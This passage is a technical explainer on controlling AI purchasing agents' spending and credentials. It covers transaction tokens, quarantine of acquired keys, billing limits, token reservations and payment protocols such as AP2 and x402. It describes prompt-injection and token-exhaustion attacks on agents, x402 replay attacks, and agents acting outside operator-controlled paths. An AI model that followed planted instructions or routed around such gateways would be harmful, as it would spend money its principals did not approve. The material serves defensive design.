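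### Tokens that describe a chain of agents

The draft *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) covers calls inside one organization and does not include a running balance. When a request enters from outside, a central service exchanges its access token for a short-lived signed token that describes the transaction. In the draft's example, an agent buys 100 Microsoft shares for a user called Alice. The token lists Alice, the agent, the action, the stock and the quantity, and it expires after 300 seconds.

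When another agent takes over, the central service replaces the token. The new token must keep the same user and transaction number, and its scope cannot be broader than the old one's. It also records which agent started the chain, which agent made the latest request, and the number of transitions between agents so far. A service can use this to refuse, for example, any payment that has passed through more than two agents.

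The count measures the length of a chain, so it doesn't limit how many helpers an agent uses. If one agent hands work to ten helpers, each helper's replacement token can show the same count of two. The quantity doesn't decrease with use either, so after 100 shares are bought, the token still describes a purchase of 100 shares until it expires. The service that places the trade therefore needs a record of the transaction number to recognize a repeat.

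Raut leaves changeable information about agents out of the token because a token records the state when the central service issued it, while a lookup returns the current state. Raut's April 2026 version said the agent field included an agent's operational constraints. The October version limits the required fields to the chain of agents and has services get the rest elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to a balance, which changes with every purchase.

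The central service should log every exchange so that investigators can reconstruct the chain. The company can't use this log as a spending record, because an agent might make several calls with one token.

The draft's most useful rule for a gateway is that tokens must never appear in the model's prompt or output, and that the model must not be able to call or skip the program that obtains them. A planted instruction can still lead the model to propose a bad purchase, but it can't make the model reveal a token it has never received.

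### Credentials the agent obtains during a run

An agent may also acquire credentials that its initial specification doesn't list. Suppose the purchasing agent buys a $100 package of price data, and the data service returns an API key. The key unlocks the data, but the service belongs to the supplier's corporate group, and the agent can also use the key to place orders on the company's account. The payment was within budget and the service delivered what it promised, but the agent can now order without the manager's approval.

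*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* addresses this gap between receiving something and being allowed to use it. The design divides an acquisition into six steps:

1. The agent proposes the purchase, and the system authorizes the attempt.
2. The ledger reserves the money.
3. The request goes to the provider.
4. The returned key goes into quarantine, where the agent can't use it.
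5. The system finds out from the provider what the key can actually do.
6. A new decision determines whether the agent may use those powers, given everything else that is already active.

If the sixth step succeeds, the agent receives a reference to the key, and a trusted program keeps the key itself and checks each use. If the provider gives too little information about what the key permits, the system must assume a reliable upper limit on those permissions or refuse to activate the key.

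The fifth step is necessary because the record of a purchase may not show what the buyer received. Two data services could have the same price, order form and receipt, but one returns a key that can only read prices, while the other returns a key that can also place orders. A monitor that sees only the transaction record must treat both purchases the same way, so it either blocks the harmless key or allows the dangerous one.

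The paper then proves two separation results, each showing that a simpler kind of check is too weak. The first shows that approving each power separately doesn't control combinations. A policy may let an agent read confidential files or publish to the internet, but not both. Both powers are on the approved list, so checking them one at a time allows the forbidden pair.

The second is that staying within a budget, however small, doesn't make acquisitions safe. For example, a policy may allow only one active worker, meaning one additional agent or machine. An agent that signs up for four free workers under four names breaks that policy without spending anything.

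A Petri net can express both rules. If activating either power takes the same single mark, the agent can't hold both, and one "worker" mark limits the agent to one worker. But the net doesn't show whether four account names belong to the same owner. The design therefore requires tracing every account to whoever controls it and counting together all grants with the same issuer, controller and policy period, so that a new name or grant doesn't start a new count.

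If the company returns the data package and gets its $100 back, the API key may still work. The budget can rise by $100, but the key still counts against the limit on active credentials until the provider proves that nobody can use it.

The tests support the logic of the design more than its readiness for use. The reference program accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, but the researchers defined these cases themselves. They also audited five outside sources, divided into 32 units, and none of the units contained everything an activation decision needs. A company that adopts the design may therefore have to reject many ordinary API keys or write its own conservative description of what each key can do.

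The safety proofs also assume that every acquisition and every use passes through the trusted program. In several incidents in 2026, agents acted outside the path their operators meant to control, and no guarantee based on a gateway holds when that happens.

### A checklist for real credentials

The questions below apply to any credential the gateway will use. The answers describe one possible setup for the purchasing agent, with an OAuth token for the supplier's shop.

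| Question | Answer for the ordering token |
|---|---|
| Who can read a copy? | Only the gateway. The model and the helper never receive it. |
| Which calls does it permit, including those that a broader scope implies? | Any order at any price, so the gateway checks the item, the supplier and the price. |
| Does it carry an amount, and does anything subtract from that amount? | It carries none. The ledger reserves the approval and $300 before the order leaves. |
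| How does the service recognize a repeated use? | By the order's permanent identifier, which every retry includes. |
| How does a helper get its share? | The ledger moves $200 to the helper, and the gateway uses a separate token to pay the carrier. |
| What should the company revoke, and how long could a stolen copy still work? | The refresh token. A stolen access token could work for up to five more minutes. |
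| What happens if the reply to a renewal is lost? | A member of staff may have to sign in again. Money for pending orders stays reserved. |
| Can the token gain scopes during the task? | Only if the specification already has a grant for the action. |
| Can a call return another credential? | Yes, if it opens an account. The gateway quarantines the new credential until it has checked what the credential can do. |
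| What else could place the same order? | A saved card in the web shop and an old API key. The company removes the card and cancels the key before the agent starts. |

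## Comparing the model with billing limits and payment systems

The purchasing agent spends its $500 on equipment, and model and cloud providers also charge for its calls. A provider's "budget" setting for these charges may work very differently from the budget in the Petri net, where a call can't start until its marks are available.

### Limits that act after the money is spent

The price of a model call depends on the length of the reply, so nobody knows it until the call ends. The provider then has to record the usage, add it to the total and compare the total with the limit. Each of these steps can lag behind the spending.

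Snowflake's *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents* describes monthly budgets for agents on the company's data platform. The customer tags an agent, sets a limit in credits (Snowflake's billing unit), and chooses small database programs to run when spending reaches certain percentages of that limit. For example, one program might send an alert at 80% and another might revoke access at 100%. Snowflake checks spending periodically, so the second program may not start until up to eight hours after the agent exceeds its budget, or up to two hours with the low-latency option.

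The delay isn't the only gap:

- The program revokes a role, so anyone who can reach the agent through another role keeps access.
- If a request starts in Snowflake CoWork, a separate product, its cost counts towards CoWork even when it calls the agent. A budget that covers only the agent misses it.
- An administrator can restore access after 100% and set a hard stop at 200%, so a limit of 10,000 credits can become 20,000.

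In Petri net terms, each call takes and returns the live mark, but no call takes any budget marks. A separate transition removes the live mark once the recorded cost is too high.

### How parallel calls pass a $500 limit

Suppose four helpers analyse supplier catalogues under a $500 usage limit. Each makes one call after another, and every call takes four minutes and costs $2. Together they spend $120 an hour and reach $500 after four hours and ten minutes. The table gives the final bill under different kinds of limit. The first two rows exclude calls still running when access ends.

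| How the limit works | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Access ends within eight hours of reaching $500 | Up to $1,460 |
| Access ends within two hours | Up to $740 |
| The gateway checks finished calls before starting another | Up to $506 |
| The gateway reserves the maximum charge, here $6, before each call | $496 |

The third row goes over the limit even though the meter has no delay. When finished calls total $498, three others may still be running, and the check lets a fourth start. Those four calls add $8.

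A company can allow for the delay by revoking access earlier. At $120 an hour, the helpers could spend up to $240 during a two-hour delay, so the company would have to revoke access at $260, or 52% of the $500 limit. With an eight-hour delay, no threshold is low enough, because the helpers could spend $960 before the revocation took effect. Even an immediate alert at 80% of the limit would give the company only 50 minutes before the helpers reached it. These calculations also require a known maximum spending rate, which a faulty loop or an attacker can increase.

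The usual fix is to reserve the maximum charge before each call, as Khan's library does, which leaves some money idle. In the example, the gateway stops with $4 unspent because it can't reserve another $6, and it must run fewer than four calls at once near the end. The idle amount grows with the number of helpers. Fifty simultaneous calls would tie up $300 to cover charges of $100.

### Reserving model tokens during an attack

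*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested reservations against attackers who try to make an agent waste model tokens. The system divides a task into fixed subtasks and gives each a single budget, which the agent can't renew by retrying, restarting or changing its name. Before every model call, the gateway reserves enough for the whole input and the longest permitted reply. Ten per cent of the total goes into a separate pool for resuming interrupted subtasks, with at most three attempts per task.

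The ledger satisfies this equation:

```
total = settled + in flight + subtask accounts + unallocated + recovery pool
```

The total is a place invariant, so settled use can't exceed it as long as no call uses more than its reservation. The hidden text that reasoning models generate could make a call exceed its reservation, just as it could make Khan's estimates too low.

A subtask's budget also has to be larger than its expected use. Suppose three calls will cost $2 each, and each needs a $6 reservation. The calls cost $6 in total, but before the last one, the subtask has already spent $4 and the gateway must reserve another $6, so the subtask needs a budget of $10. Chen and colleagues calculate this requirement from normal runs and set budgets near the upper end of the results.

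The test compared the system with an agent that had the same subtasks but no budgets or gateway. It used 127 tasks, mostly in customer service, and two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Without attacks, Qwen completed 76% of tasks under either system, and average token use rose by 0.2% with the budgets. The next table shows Qwen's results under the strongest version of each attack.

| Attack | Average model tokens, without → with the system | Tasks completed, without → with |
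|---|---|---|
| Four long messages that stay in the model's input | 274,700 → 212,800 | 57% → 43% |
| One tool result padded with 512 KiB of text | 912,800 → about 211,000 | 3 points lower with the system |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 → 207,200 | 43% → 48% |

The system saved most against padded tool results. It saved less against long messages and also completed fewer tasks, so an attacker can still stop useful work despite a firm limit. The recovery pool reduced this problem. Without it, average completion across all attack strengths fell from 58% to 21% for long messages, from 64% to 23% for padded tool results and from 55% to 31% for false errors.

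These results don't show how much the reservations contributed. The full system also limits the size of tool results and shortens the history passed between subtasks, and Chen and colleagues didn't compare it with a simple token limit.

### Card payments as resource transitions

The agent's order has a known price, but paying by card still takes more than one step. The merchant first asks the bank that issued the card to authorize $300. The issuer reduces the available credit without transferring money. Later, often when the goods ship, the merchant captures the payment, which charges the company.

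In the earlier units of $100, the main transitions are:

| Event | Marks it takes | Marks it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization of $300 | 3 available | 3 held |
| Full capture | 3 held | 3 charged |
| Final capture of only $200 | 3 held | 2 charged, 1 available |
| Cancellation of the authorization | 3 held | 3 available |
| Refund of $100 | 1 charged | 1 refunded |
| Chargeback of $300 | 3 charged | 3 disputed |

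In a refund, the merchant sends money back. In a chargeback, the cardholder disputes the payment and the issuer reverses it. A model in which money is spent once covers an authorization followed by a full capture, but not the other four events. Adding them raises questions that the specification has to answer.

A partial capture may not be final. On a $300 authorization, a merchant might capture $200 for a lamp now and $100 for its shade next week. If the gateway releases the remaining $100 after the first capture, the agent may spend money that the merchant will still take. In some trades, the final charge can also exceed the authorization, such as when a restaurant adds a tip.

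When a payment authorization expires, the issuer releases its hold, but the merchant may still submit the charge late. An expired authorization, like a missing reply, therefore doesn't prove that the money is safe to reuse.

The table keeps refunds separate from the "available" amount, and only the finance office can return them to the budget. If every refund went straight back into "available", an agent could repeatedly buy and return equipment, making thousands of dollars in payments while its net spending stayed within $500. A refund also shouldn't restore the manager's approval unless she intended to approve a replacement.

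A merchant can contest a chargeback and recover the money. If the agent has already spent the disputed $300 on another order and the merchant wins, total spending reaches $600. The gateway should therefore keep the money in the "disputed" state until the result is final.

The card issuer's balance doesn't replace the company's ledger. If the card has a $10,000 credit limit, the issuer may approve a charge that exceeds the agent's $500 budget. The company can get a separate card with a $500 limit, but it still has to record any payments made by other means in its ledger.

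### Mandates, limits and single use

Payment schemes for agents add signed evidence of what the buyer authorized. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, calls this evidence a mandate. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe its version 0.2, which supports purchases while the user is away. For the lamp, the process would be:

1. The manager approves open mandates that state her conditions, such as the item and a $300 limit. They also name the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
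2. The merchant signs a checkout with the final items and price.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout. They contain its hash, a short code computed from the signed checkout, so they don't fit a different one.
4. The merchant verifies the mandate for the purchase. A credential provider verifies the mandate for the payment and issues a payment credential limited to the checkout.

Aviv and colleagues require verifiers to accept each closed mandate only once. An open mandate may support several purchases, but only if its conditions allow repetition and the total stays within its limit. In linear logic, the open mandate behaves like this:

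```
open(N) ⊗ (price ≤ N)  ⊸  closed(checkout, price) ⊗ open(N − price)
```

A signed mandate can't change after a purchase, so a verifier has to record how much of the budget is left. If two credential providers keep separate records, each could accept the same open mandate up to its full limit. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) compares mandates to the signed tokens in OAuth, which don't count uses either.

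The card networks Visa and Mastercard announced card tokens for agents in 2025. A card token is a substitute card number that the network can restrict, for example to one agent or merchant. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) uses delegated payment tokens, with limits on the amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry date. Because an ACP token applies to one checkout, its limit doesn't cover the agent's purchases elsewhere.

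The x402 protocol is for small payments over the web. When an agent requests a paid resource, the server replies with the HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The agent signs a payment authorization and repeats the request. A service called a facilitator then checks the authorization and submits the transfer to a blockchain. The authorization contains a nonce, which the blockchain accepts only once.

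| Scheme | Where the limit is | What should work only once | Who keeps the running balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | In the signed mandate | A closed mandate | The parties that verify mandates |
| Card network token | In the token's settings | Depends on those settings | The issuer |
| ACP | In the delegated payment token | Completing a checkout | The company, across checkouts |
| x402 | In each signed authorization | The transfer on the blockchain | The blockchain, for the payer's account |

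If the agent can pay by card and through x402, neither the card issuer nor the blockchain has a complete total, so the company needs a rule that adds up payments from every source. Airre and Lijour define a rule in *Stablecoins as the Monetary Substrate for AI Agents* that allows a payment only if it and all earlier payments in the same period add up to no more than the limit. The total also has to include pending payments.

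### One payment, many deliveries

A server can deliver a paid service many times for a payment that the blockchain accepts only once. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, sent the same signed payment 1,000 times at once to a server on a test network. In the strongest round, the server delivered the paid resource 248 times while the blockchain recorded one payment. The blockchain correctly rejected the repeats, but the server hadn't recorded that the payment had already bought a response. The server should have claimed the payment's identifier and the resource in one indivisible step before delivering anything.

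The opposite failure costs the buyer money. In another test, Li and colleagues copied an authorization from the request and submitted it to the blockchain before the facilitator could. The transfer took the buyer's money, but the server's own attempt to settle then failed because the nonce had been used, so the server replied with "Payment Required" again. An agent that treats this reply as proof that it hasn't paid will sign a new authorization and pay twice. The gateway should check the blockchain for the first payment before it lets the agent try again.

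In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for similar faults in x402, AP2, ACP and the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP). They used Tamarin, a program that checks models of security protocols. Its rules consume "linear" facts and keep "persistent" ones, much as a linear logic proof treats Δ and Γ. For each fault, they added the missing condition to the model, then checked that the fault had disappeared and that an honest payment could still succeed.

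Several of their findings concern quantities and single use:

| Protocol | What can happen | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| MPP | The server records a charge, the reply is lost, and a retry records it again | Save the request's identifier, cost and result together |
| MPP | The payment succeeds but delivery fails, and a simple retry pays again | Record a right to delivery when the payment succeeds |
| ACP | One interface requires an identifier for retries, but its MCP version doesn't, so a repeated request can place another order | Make the identifier compulsory in both |
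| x402 | The server accepts a signed voucher and delivers, but the buyer withdraws the money before the server collects it | Reserve the money before delivery |

The last case has the same weakness as the cheques in Garg and colleagues' bank example.

Jiang and colleagues examined 86 cases and report 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies. They found these in models built from specifications and related code, so deployed services may not have them. They also tested the 13 new x402 findings on three implementations. They reproduced five on all three and the other eight on only one, because the other two implementations had extra checks or lacked the relevant feature.

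AP2 has had less practical testing. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment, so they built their own. They rate replayed mandates as a medium risk, and slightly higher when several agents can present the same mandate at once. They also point out that signatures don't protect what happens before signing. A planted instruction can lead an agent to sign a valid mandate for the wrong purchase.

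### Spendable amounts enforced by code

Some blockchain programs enforce a running balance directly. Under ERC-20, the standard interface for digital coins on Ethereum, an account owner can call `approve` to let another account spend up to a set allowance of the owner's coins with `transferFrom`. Each payment normally reduces both the allowance and the owner's balance, so the allowance is consumable, unlike the amount written into an OAuth token.

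Allowances can add up to more than the balance. An owner with $500 can give two helpers allowances of $300 each. Together, the helpers can't spend more than the $500 balance, but one may be unable to spend its full $300 because the other has already used the money. To limit the helpers to $200 in total, the company has to put $200 in a separate account and give them allowances from that.

Changing an allowance creates a well-known race. Suppose a helper may spend $300 and the company wants to lower this to $200:

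| Event | Allowance | Helper's total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $300 | $0 |
| The company sends the change, but the helper spends $300 before it takes effect | $0 | $300 |
| The change takes effect | $200 | $300 |
| The helper spends the new allowance | $0 | $500 |

The fault is that `approve` overwrites whatever allowance it finds. A linear rule would consume the old grant to produce the new one:

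```
allowance(300) ⊸ allowance(200)
```

Once the helper has spent the $300, this rule no longer applies. Some coins offer a function that lowers the allowance by a given amount, which works similarly because subtracting $100 from zero fails. With plain `approve`, the company should set the allowance to zero, wait for that change to take effect, and check what the helper has spent before setting a new amount.

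For convenience, some applications ask for an unlimited allowance, which many coin contracts never reduce as it is spent. The application can then keep spending, up to the owner's whole balance. Airre and Lijour recommend that agents using x402 receive approvals only for exact amounts and short periods.

The Move language, which Khan mentions as an alternative to Rust, puts ownership into the type of the asset. A Move type can have abilities such as `copy` and `drop`, and a budget type would have neither:

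```move
struct Budget has store { units: u64 }     // no copy, no drop
```

A program that receives such a budget can't duplicate or discard it. The program must store the budget, pass it on, or return it to the module that defines the type. Only that module can create, split or destroy budgets. A verifier checks these rules in the compiled program before the blockchain runs it. Because programs can't discard a budget, its type is linear, whereas Rust's types are affine.

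Move also avoids a limitation of Khan's library, which protects a budget only within one process. On a blockchain, the budget is in the shared record, so transferring $200 to a helper removes it from the agent's account even if the agent and helper run on different machines. But like Rust's compiler, Move's verifier doesn't check the arithmetic, so a faulty `split` function could turn one budget of $500 into two of $300.

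The company could represent the manager's approval in the same way and write an order function that takes both the approval and $300. No program could then use the same approval to pay for a second order. To prevent a second lamp from arriving, the supplier would also have to link each shipment to one such payment.
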